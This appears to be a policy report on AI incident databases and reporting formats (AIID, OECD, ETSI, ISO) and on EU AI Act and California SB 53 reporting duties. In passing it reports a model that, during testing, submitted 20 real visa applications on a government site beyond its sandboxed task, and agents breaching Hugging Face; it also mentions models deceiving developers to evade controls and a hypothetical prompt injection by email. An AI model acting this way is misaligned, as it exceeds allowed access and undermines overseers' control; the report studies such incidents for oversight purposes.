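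The study also reports kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders check 100 incidents for financial loss, and each answers "yes" 90 times. If they answered at random at those rates, they would still agree on 82% of incidents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 90% figure suggests.

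Overall, the two coders' kappa was between 0.61 and 0.80, a range that researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. But for one category, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was only 0.17. The overall figure can include categories on which coders barely agree, so anyone using a single category should check the kappa for that category.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly give the articles to a language model. The results vary a lot:

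- In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, and the authors advised using models only to assist people.
- For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo coded 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another public database. On 200 that people had also coded, it was wrong about 13% of the time on what somebody did to repair the harm, and 21% of the time on who was involved.
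- In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the model scored 0.76 with one human coder and 0.81 with the other, higher than the 0.66 they scored with each other.

Models have improved since 2024, but the figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't show by how much. The last result is encouraging because it suggests that a model can apply a taxonomy about as consistently as a person. The labels could still be wrong, since a model and two people can all misread a vague article in the same way.

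Some teams have several models vote on how to classify each incident. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope", and reports most confidence where all three agreed. It reports less confidence in its counts for 342 AI harm cases written like journalism, as most AIID reports are.

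The MIT AI Risk Repository now uses a model to classify the AIID's reports. Its *AI Incident Tracker* describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts, but the article presenting the evidence was still forthcoming.

### The OECD lets software find the incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates the earlier steps too. A news platform supplies groups of articles that seem to describe the same AI-related event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. By spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the AIID.

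*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difference. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so stories about a death and the resulting lawsuit months later can become two incidents. It also picks up general articles about a trend.

Researchers searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplication is probably less severe for other topics, because suicides that lead to lawsuits get unusually long coverage, but anyone who counts the monitor's entries without reading them still runs a big risk of overcounting cases.

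The AIID has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group of people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across, so if a few of the most active lost interest, the database could show a drop in AI incidents even if the actual number had not fallen.

AIID entries also vary enormously in how many instances of harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues' software matched two entries to self-harm for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two broad entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

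### Reports can double while AI gets safer

Even perfect coding and deduplication wouldn't turn press reports into a rate. Here is an invented example of a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about medicine | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| People harmed | 200 | 200 |
| Harm per 10,000 conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Share of cases that reach the news | 10% | 20% |
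| Cases in the database | 20 | 40 |

The chatbot's rate of harm per conversation halved, but the number of conversations doubled, so the number of people harmed didn't change. The database shows twice as many cases because journalists became more interested in the subject. A researcher who sees only the bottom row can't tell this from a year in which harm doubled. To correct for this, the researcher would need both the number of conversations and the share of cases that reach the news. That share is usually harder to find, because nobody has a list of the cases that journalists missed.

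Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot responded badly grew by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

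I would not rely on those percentages. The calculation applies OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations to all such conversations on every chatbot, which probably overstates the share of bad responses. It is more believable that use grew while harm per conversation fell, but Mengesha and colleagues put the chance of this at only 59% after allowing for errors in their estimates. An increase of 1.6 million bad responses is also bad news even if the rate fell.

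Press attention also distorts comparisons between kinds of harm. For an incident to enter a database, somebody has to notice the harm, blame an AI, record it and tell someone. The database's editors then have to find the incident and accept it. If an incident has a 50% chance of passing each of these six steps, it has less than a 2% chance of getting in. At 90% per step, the chance is 53%. A shocking chatbot conversation in the United States is much closer to the 90% example, while a biased credit model in a country where few people speak English is closer to the 50% one. In March 2023, more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Frase and Dixon say that reports from the public tend to peak when a topic is new and then drop.

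A few technologies have good denominators for incident rates. Self-driving car companies count miles, and in his talk McGregor used self-driving cars as an example of a technology that is spreading while becoming safer per mile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared the growth of AI use in general with the growth of incidents and concluded that use is growing substantially faster. But its incident index, which the paper describes as very noisy, mixes AIID cases with lawsuits and company reports of banned users. If journalists write about a smaller share of AI failures as such failures become familiar, the same pattern would appear even if AI were no safer.

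### The maintainers' reply

The people who run the AIID mostly agree with these criticisms. Atherton and McGregor call it "strongest as a map of documented events" and weakest as a statistical census. They ask researchers not to present its counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of use, and warn that a company may have many entries because it sells many products. McGregor also co-wrote the Mengesha paper, which tries to supply the missing measures of use.

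The database is meant to stop people from repeating known failures. Its main intended users are product managers, risk officers and engineers, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). An engineer building a legal drafting tool can learn from the Sullivan & Cromwell case without knowing what percentage of motions contain invented material. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, CSET has since used the records in this way to study how harms come about.

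This is a good defence, but it makes the missing causes a more serious problem. An engineer needs to know why a system failed, and journalists usually can't find out. Turri and Dzombak (2022) argue in *Why We Need to Know More* that finding the underlying cause may require the system's inputs and outputs, its training data or a log of changes to the model. The companies involved may have these, but news articles rarely include them. Even the product's name can mislead. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system named in 2022 may be technically very different from one with the same name in 2026.

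## The OECD field list and the standards built on it

A company that reports its own AI failure can supply facts that journalists rarely get, such as which model the system was running and what had changed the day before. In 2025, the OECD published a shared list of fields for reporting AI incidents. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and IT, turned the list into a machine-readable format in March 2026. ISO and IEC, which publish technical standards used worldwide, are drafting a longer version.

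The list is short, and it would make reports from different countries much easier to compare. But investigators would learn little from it about why a system failed, and software can't use ETSI's version until its errors are fixed.

### How 88 fields became 29

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate fields from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor of news stories, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 that they considered important for other reasons.

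| Group | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as title, date and product | 14 | 9 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 |
| People affected, rights and principles | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Training data and inputs | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| The system's task and autonomy | 5 | 2 |
| Other, such as action taken | 6 | 3 |

Technical fields were cut the most. Only four of the 25 candidates about data and models remain, and one of those is about the licence for using the system. The other three are checkboxes, each with a short explanation, for incidents linked to the training data, the model or the interaction of several AI systems.

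The selection rule probably explains part of this. Two of the four sources rely mainly on news stories, and a third covers products that may contain no AI, so a technical detail was unlikely to appear in three of them.

The OECD made seven fields mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Countries can make more of the OECD's fields mandatory on their own forms.

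Of the mandatory fields, the one for how the AI relates to the incident comes closest to recording a cause. Its choices are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, "overreliance and intentional misuse", human error, and failure to comply with the law. A reporter can pick several. The fourth choice oddly covers both a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong suggestion and someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. A researcher who wants to count misuse has to separate the two by using an optional checkbox for wrongful or unintended use or reading the descriptions.

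### An invoice mix-up in ETSI's format

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) keeps all 29 OECD fields and adds one for the format version. It requires that field and the seven that are mandatory in the OECD list, and makes the other 22 optional.

Here is an invented incident. A Dutch office-supply wholesaler uses an AI agent to email its invoices. On the night of 8 June 2026, the agent's supplier switches it to a newer language model, which the supplier buys from another company. The next morning the agent sends 214 customers' invoices to the wrong people. Customers start to call, and at 11:40 the wholesaler turns the agent off. Its privacy officer files a report that afternoon, following ETSI's written instructions:

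| Field | Required? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Format and basic facts** | | |
| Format version | Yes | 1.0.1 |
| Title | Yes | Email agent sent invoices to wrong customers |
| Description | Yes | Our agent emailed 214 customers' invoices to other customers. We turned it off at 11:40. |
| AI's relation to the incident | Yes | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Yes | Privacy officer's name and email address; AI system user |
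| Date of first occurrence | No | 2026-06-09 |
| Country | No | Netherlands |
| Supporting material | Yes | Link to the notice sent to customers |
| Product name and version | No | The email agent, version 3.1 |
| Developer or deployer | No | The agent's supplier; the wholesaler |
| **Harm** | | |
| Severity | Yes | Incident |
| Harm type | Yes | Human or fundamental rights |
| Quantification of harm | No | 214 customers |
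| Unintended or wrongful use | No | No |
| **People, rights and principles** | | |
| Affected parties | No | Consumer; business |
| Impact on human rights | No | Yes: customers saw other customers' purchases |
| AI principles affected | No | Privacy; robustness |
| **Economic context** | | |
| Industry | No | 46 (wholesale trade) |
| Business function | No | Accounting |
| Critical infrastructure | No | Blank |
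| Breadth of deployment | No | Narrow (company or city) |
| **Data and model** | | |
| Link to training data | No | Blank |
| Link to the model | No | Yes: began after a model update |
| Usage rights | No | Fee-based |
| Several AI systems involved | No | No |
| **Task and autonomy** | | |
| AI task | No | Sending email (own wording) |
| Autonomy | No | High (human out of the loop) |
| **Other** | | |
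| Action taken | No | Ceasing; mitigation |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Blank |
| Additional information | No | Blank |

This privacy officer included the date, country, product and supplier, but a busier one could have left them all out and still filed a complete report under ETSI's rules. The supplier could then have read the report without realising that it concerned its own agent.

The required fields aren't the easiest to fill in, either. Anyone at the wholesaler knows the date and the country, but choosing a severity takes some legal knowledge. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) uses the EU AI Act's wording to define a serious incident, which includes any infringement of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights. Sending customers' invoices to strangers arguably qualifies, but it also fits ETSI's definition of an ordinary incident,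 which includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Two careful privacy officers could therefore choose different severities for the same event, and a researcher comparing their companies would see a difference that doesn't exist.

The harm type is required even when no harm occurred. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During testing, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Someone reporting this case could choose "hazard" as the severity but would still have to choose a type of harm, presumably one that might have followed. Researchers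 who count types of harm should therefore exclude hazards first.

The privacy officer had to write in their own description of the agent's task, because ETSI's choices include chatbots, forecasting and object detection but nothing close to sending email. The OECD's list had a closer option, "content generation", but ETSI left it out.

### What three readers still cannot learn

The mix-up has at least two plausible explanations. The new model may have misread the customer table. Or the model may have worked correctly, but the same update changed the email lookup software so that it returned the address from the next row. Going back to the old model would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. On the afternoon of the incident, the wholesaler would fill in all 30 fields the same way in either case.

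Here is what each reader would still need to find out:

- **A regulator** would want to know who received the invoices, whether they deleted them, and whether anyone had checked the agent's work after the update. The most urgent question is whether the supplier's other clients have the same problem, and the wholesaler can't answer it.
- **An engineer** would need to know which models the agent used before and after the update, what instructions and customer data it received, and where it got each address. "Version 3.1" is no help, because the supplier changed the model without changing the product's version number.
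- **A researcher** would need to know how many invoices the agent sent. If it sent 250 that morning, it got nearly all of them wrong. If it sent 200,000, it got about one in 930 wrong. The researcher also can't tell whether "direct cause" is a finding or the privacy officer's first guess.

The wholesaler could put some of this in the description or the box for additional information, but nothing in the format would prompt it to. Much of what the engineer needs would be in the agent's logs, if the supplier keeps them. ISO and IEC are preparing a separate standard for logs, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* lists it as a final draft.

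### A report without a number

ETSI's format has no field for a report number or an incident number. Part 1 defines an identifier, a string of letters and digits unique to each incident, but Part 2 never uses it. The "$id" line in the technical annex is for the web address of the format itself, and ETSI left part of that address as "[tbd]".

Suppose the wholesaler finds another 31 misdirected invoices three days later and files a new report with a total of 245. Software can't determine whether this is a correction or a second incident. A database that counted both would record 459 affected customers. Reports from the supplier or a customer would be just as hard to match to the incident.

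STIX, the format for cyber threat data, avoids the first problem by giving each item a permanent identifier and a modification time. An AI incident format could do the same. The database that receives the first report could assign a number with its own prefix, like the AI Incident Database's "AIID", and later reporters could quote that number.

The format also has no way to mark how a report may be shared. Its "usage rights" field refers to the AI system's licence, not to the report. The privacy officer therefore can't indicate that the supplier may see the whole report while researchers should get it without names.

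Other faults look like simple mistakes. ETSI's annex contains a schema, a file that software can use to check whether a report is valid. It is missing several commas and quotation marks, so software can't read it as JSON, the data format ETSI chose. The severity list contains "incident" twice and lacks the OECD's "disaster", although Part 1 defines an AI disaster. In the list for quantifying harm, the OECD's "number of affected stakeholders" is shortened to "quantification". The field for supporting material has the description that belongs to the developer field.

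An editor could quickly fix all of these errors. A more serious one is that ETSI's written instructions let reporters choose several answers in many fields and add their own, while the schema allows exactly one answer from the list. If someone fixed only the punctuation, software that enforced the schema would reject the wholesaler's report because it names both consumers and businesses as affected.

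The submitter field has the worst mismatch between ETSI's instructions and its schema. The instructions call for a name, a postal address and a usable email address, but the schema accepts only an affiliation, such as "AI system user". A regulator would receive a valid report with no contact details for the person who submitted it. ETSI surely didn't intend this, and programmers will probably work around it. But if each company repairs the schema in its own way, their reports will no longer be compatible.

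### A directory that anyone can copy

Part 1 of ETSI's specification covers how to find incident reports. Existing AI incident databases use different fields, and there is no common way to discover the databases. ETSI proposes a directory with a short entry for each resource. An entry must contain the format version, a contact, and the resource's type, name and address. It can also state who has access, such as "Members only".

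A resource can be a database, a technical specification, additional information about incidents, or another directory. Because directories can list other directories, the system needs no central office. If a university in Brazil starts a database of AI failures in hospitals, it can publish an entry on its own server. Other directories can copy the entry or link to the university's list, and a researcher in Japan can find the database without anyone having approved it. ETSI took the design from GCVE, a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre supports.

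A directory of databases is a sensible way to start, because governments and companies are unlikely to agree on one organisation to hold all their reports. But it leaves no organisation responsible for checking the quality of a listed database or spotting an incident that appears in several of them. Without a shared incident number, the directory would help researchers find more reports but not work out how many incidents they describe.

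While preparing the specification, ETSI found that people working on AI safety need different information from people working on AI security. It also identified three groups of users: outside organisations that collect incidents, governments that run national databases, and AI companies that handle vulnerabilities in their own products.

ETSI does not explain the split in detail, but the invoice case shows why it exists. Suppose the cause was a hidden instruction that an attacker had put in an email to the wholesaler, rather than the model or the address software. A security team would want the exact text of the instruction and to keep it secret until the supplier had fixed the weakness. A safety researcher would not need the text but would want to publish the case.

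In March 2026 ETSI listed a third part of the specification, a "Security Container", which would give security teams their own format. A separate format seems reasonable, but the two formats will need a common incident number. On the first afternoon the privacy officer doesn't know whether the wholesaler has suffered an attack or a malfunction, and a common number would let someone who starts with the wrong format switch without starting again.

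### ISO's longer draft

In spring 2025 the OECD presented its list to the ISO and IEC committee on AI and asked the committee to write an international standard. Work on the standard, ISO/IEC 25870, began that July. According to Garris, the standard's editor, the working draft has 36 fields in five groups: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, incident analysis, and other. The incident group is the largest and mainly describes the harm. The editors want to keep the standard compatible with the OECD's list.

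The target date for the ISO standard is 19 October 2027. In mid-2026, ISO's official project page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, still listed it at stage 20.00, with a working group draft. The draft has to pass through three more stages before publication, so the number of fields could easily change.

The group of fields called "incident analysis" may give causes more space than the OECD did, but Garris's outline doesn't list them. He describes the draft as a "minimally sufficient" set, meant to complement existing forms rather than replace them. For example, a hospital whose AI scanner injured a patient could file its usual medical device report and add the fields about AI. The team has compared the draft with reporting systems for medical devices, consumer products and software vulnerabilities, and with the EU and California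 AI laws.

### Two lists with room for causes

In January 2025, shortly before the OECD published its list, two other teams proposed longer or more technical lists. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out CSET's components for mandatory reports, based on AI incident databases and on reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Agarwal and Nene, who work for the Indian government, proposed 30 fields for incident databases.

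| | ETSI | Dixon and Frase | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | No | No | Yes |
| Version | Optional | In attached documents | Own field |
| Cause | AI's relation to the incident; checkboxes for data and model | Technical factors; other factors | Own field |
| Severity | Choice from a list | Seven factors | Own field |
| Safeguards already in place | No | Yes | No |
| When it ended | No | Yes | No |
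| Submitter's details | Required | Depends on the system | Withheld from the public |

Dixon and Frase record technical causes, such as a malfunction or poisoned data, separately from other factors, such as weak management or misuse. The wholesaler could enter the model update under technical causes and the lack of any check on outgoing email under other factors. Recording both is more useful than choosing between "direct cause" and "human error", because both can be true and each suggests a different remedy.

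Dixon and Frase also break severity into facts that a reporter can often supply without a legal opinion, including how many people were exposed, for how long, how often, and whether the damage can be undone. In the invoice incident, 214 customers were exposed once, for one morning, and the damage can't really be undone because nobody can make a stranger forget what they read. Dixon and Frase leave combining these factors into a score for later work. A regulator could still rank incidents by the number of people exposed, which ETSI's severity list doesn't allow.

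Dixon and Frase want companies to attach system cards, model cards and datasheets for the technical details. These are standard descriptions of an AI system, its model and its training data, and they would help an engineer identify the model. But developers write them before the incident, so they can't show what the agent did on the morning of 9 June. The wholesaler probably wouldn't have them, so the supplier would need to file its own report.

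Dixon and Frase would require reports of incidents and near misses but leave other hazards to voluntary reporting, partly because they fear that too many reports about risks would overwhelm the people who read them. The triage problems at NCMEC suggest that this fear is justified. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form with fields for a description, the AI system and the circumstances.

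Agarwal and Nene started by comparing the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection. Of the 26 fields they wanted the public to see, only five were in both (the incident's number, title and date, and the system's developer and deployer), and six were in neither.

The schema's cause field accepts anything a reporter enters. For telecoms, power grids and similar infrastructure, the schema adds fixed choices: AI misconfiguration, a missed maintenance warning, a security vulnerability, or human error. The paper describes no trial of the schema on real incidents, so it isn't clear how often reporters could fill in the cause or would agree on it.

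A cause field can also mislead readers if people fill it in too early. The privacy officer would probably write "model update" on the first afternoon, and that guess could stay in a database for years after an engineer traced the problem to the address software. Reporters should be able to mark a cause as known or potential, as the AI Incident Database's coders do, and to change it later.

### The case for a short list

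The proposal for the ISO standard, which BSI published for comment as *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, makes the main argument for agreeing on a list early. Governments are starting to require reports, and if each designs its own fields, companies will have to fill in several forms for one incident. Aligning those forms later will be much harder than agreeing on a list now. More than 60 experts worked on the OECD's list and 44 countries approved it, which would be difficult to repeat.

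The United States may soon have to decide whether to base its AI incident reports on the OECD's field list. In October 2026 a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to flag incidents to the government, according to Hoefer, who argues for a shared factual record. If the process starts from the OECD's list, researchers will be able to compare American reports with others without converting them field by field and losing whatever doesn't match.

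A short list also lets ordinary people report. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD's introduction to the list for policymakers, describes a woman who paid €830,000 to fraudsters after deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced her that she was talking to Brad Pitt. She could report what happened and what she lost, but she could not know which model made the images. If the model's name and version were compulsory, she would have to abandon the report or invent an answer.

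This is a strong argument against requiring technical details from everyone, but it doesn't justify ETSI's choice of required fields. The woman would know her country and roughly when the messages began, but both fields are optional. She would have to say where her supporting material is, preferably with a web link, even though her evidence might be private messages on her phone. The OECD's version would at least let her upload them.

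### Better for statistics than for investigation

The OECD never presented the list as a tool for finding causes. Perset and colleagues wrote that policymakers might need further guidelines to get information about causes from those with privileged access to it. The proposal posted by BSI states that the list isn't designed for monitoring products after their release or for proving that an AI system caused an incident, which it leaves to the appropriate authority. So it isn't fair to fault the OECD for failing to explain the invoice mix-up. The risk is that a government will adopt the list, collect thousands of reports and assume that it can learn from them why AI systems fail.

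The list has weaknesses even for statistics. If a quarter of reports omit the date and, independently, a quarter omit the country, a researcher can place only 56% of reports on a chart of incidents by country and year (0.75 × 0.75). The missing ones may also differ from the rest. Requiring both fields, but allowing "unknown" as an answer, would fix most of this with almost no extra work for the reporter. A blank can mean either that the reporter didn't know or that they didn't bother to answer, while "unknown" is an explicit response. The same rule would work for the product and its version.

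Even if countries use the same fields, their incident totals won't be comparable while they define an AI incident differently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

The OECD's list would work well as the fast first report in a two-stage system if it included an incident number. The wholesaler's supplier could then add the model versions and the confirmed cause under the same number, and a regulator could require this second report only from companies that have the information.

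Someone still needs to check the reports that companies write. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant AI incidents. Recent experience supports this recommendation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that some incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, led to voluntary investigations. These produced concrete lessons about what developers should change, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

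## What the EU and California require in a report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are two of the first laws to require AI incident reports. The AI Act's reporting rules for AI systems cover only "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running a power grid. SB 53 covers only the most powerful models and, with one exception, only events that injure people or cause enormous damage. Neither law would be likely to require a report about the Dutch wholesaler's AI agent that sent invoices to the wrong customers, or about the $25 million deepfake fraud.

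The EU also has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many tasks and are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. That makes three reporting regimes:

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, plus a voluntary code of practice | SB 53 |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer |
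| Who reports | The system's provider, sometimes its deployer | The model's developer | The model's developer; the public may |
| Who receives it | A national regulator | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15, 10 or 2 days | 15, 10, 5 or 2 days | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in danger |
| Content | Draft template in five sections | Nine items | Four items |
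| Later reports | A complete report | Every four weeks, then a final one | Optional |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | The same | Exempt from public records law |
| Onward sharing | European Commission; rights bodies | National authorities, where appropriate | Governor, legislature, state agencies, federal government |

### Which duties apply in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). The EU's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

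In July 2026 the EU delayed most of its rules for high-risk systems, but Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX of the Act, which the delay did not cover. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

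Providers already have to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. Providers could therefore argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027, though a cautious provider would report anyway. Researchers should not expect many reports before then, or take a low number as evidence that these systems are safe.

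The details may also change. The law required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced drafts that September, and the Commission does not appear to have published final versions.

### How Article 73 works

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text of the law, allows at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

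Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a Spanish supermarket chain discovers that its hiring software has been rejecting women because of their sex. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a nearly identical example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights. The chain, as the deployer, should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the chain takes over the provider's duties. The report is due by 16 March, and the Spanish regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the chain had used the software in three countries at once, the deadline could be 3 March.

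Two days is very little time to investigate a hiring system, so the law lets the provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

The draft guidance limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, because the Commission wanted to exclude reports that need no action. But a provider that receives a complaint from one rejected applicant can't tell the scale from that complaint. Someone would first have to compare hundreds of rejections, and a reporting template can't ensure that this happens.

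Indirect harm counts, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. The definition excludes harm from use that is both wrong and unexpected, and so excludes much deliberate misuse.

Reports of some of the most serious harms will go to other regulators. If an AI medical device injures a patient, the provider files a medical device report. Article 73 requires reports about these devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance treats power, water and many financial incidents similarly, since other EU laws require reports of them. This spares companies from reporting twice, but the other forms may have no field for whether AI was involved. A researcher who counted only Article 73 reports could easily conclude that AI often discriminates and almost never injures patients.

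### The Commission's template, field by field

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has five sections. The software's provider might fill in its first report like this:

| Fields | Entry |
|---|---|
| **1. Administrative information** | |
| Regulator, and the regulator's reference number | The Spanish regulator; number blank until it assigns one |
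| Dates of the report, the incident and its detection, and when the company realised it had to report | 14 March; 10 January to 1 March; 1 March, 09:30; 5 March |
| Type of report; date of the next one | Initial; 14 April |
| Classification | Infringement of fundamental rights obligations |
| Submitter, provider and representative, with contact details | The provider's compliance officer |
| Other authorities already told, and under which law | None |
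| **2. AI system** | |
| EU database number, name, description and intended purpose | The hiring software; ranks job applications |
| Model; catalogue, serial and lot numbers; software and firmware versions | Software version 4.2; the rest blank |
| **3. Incident** | |
| What went wrong, its effects and the likely cause | Ranked women lower for warehouse jobs; about 900 rejected; perhaps caused by new training data |
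| Estimated number of users affected | 1, or 900 |
| Who was operating the system; remedial actions | Professional user; chain stopped using it |
| Initial reporter, with contact details | The chain's head of recruitment |
| **4. Provider's analysis** | |
| Preliminary findings, actions so far, further investigation planned | Comparing versions 4.1 and 4.2 |
| Root cause, or why the incident is not reportable after all | Blank until the final report |
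| Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, and whether it is still adequate | Not yet reviewed |
| **5. General comments** | Blank |

An investigator could do much more with this format than with ETSI's. The regulator's reference number links later reports to the first one, and the report type shows whether the root cause is blank because it was too early to know or because it was never found. A provider can also close a case as not reportable, with a reason, so a false alarm need not stay in the data as an incident.

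The field for users affected is poorly worded. The supermarket chain is the software's only user here, but the software harmed 900 applicants, so one provider would enter 1 and another would enter 900 for the same event.

Several of the template's fields, such as the lot number and the "manufacturer awareness date", seem to come from forms for physical products. The template has no field for the general-purpose model inside the software. If ten hiring products in ten countries used the same language model and failed in the same way, their reports would share no entry that software could match. The cause is also entered as free text, so a researcher would have to read every report to find those that mention training data.

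### Telling the regulator before changing the system

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Under the European Commission's draft, alteration can include software updates, new settings, overwritten training data, edited logs and switched-off monitoring tools. If the hiring software's provider retrained the model the day after the chain called, nobody could test the version that had rejected the 900 women.

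The provider must inform the regulator but doesn't need its permission, so the rule shouldn't delay an urgent repair for long. The best approach is usually to stop using the system, save a copy of it with its logs and settings, tell the regulator, and then repair it. Saving a copy is harder for a provider that rents its language model from another company, because that company may replace the model without keeping the old version available.

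### What developers of general-purpose models report

The AI Act tells developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't list what to include. The code of practice does, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, hosts the full text. A first report should contain seven things:

- start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
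- the chain of events
- the model
- what evidence exists of the model's role
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that authorities do

Companies can provide two more items later, a root cause analysis and any related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. The root cause analysis should cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. An engineer trying to explain the invoice mix-up would need this kind of information, but neither the OECD's list nor the Commission's template specifically includes it. Companies also have to record which items they don't yet know.

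The deadlines resemble those of Article 73, and companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. Companies also agree to look for incidents in news reports and incident databases, so an entry in the AI Incident Database could lead to an official report.

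The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident that took 26 weeks to resolve would produce one initial report, six updates and one final report. A database that failed to link them would show eight incidents. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template the Commission published for these reports in November 2025 has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is strange, and the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems does include such a field.

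### California's four answers

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
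- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury

A fourth kind of incident doesn't require any harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

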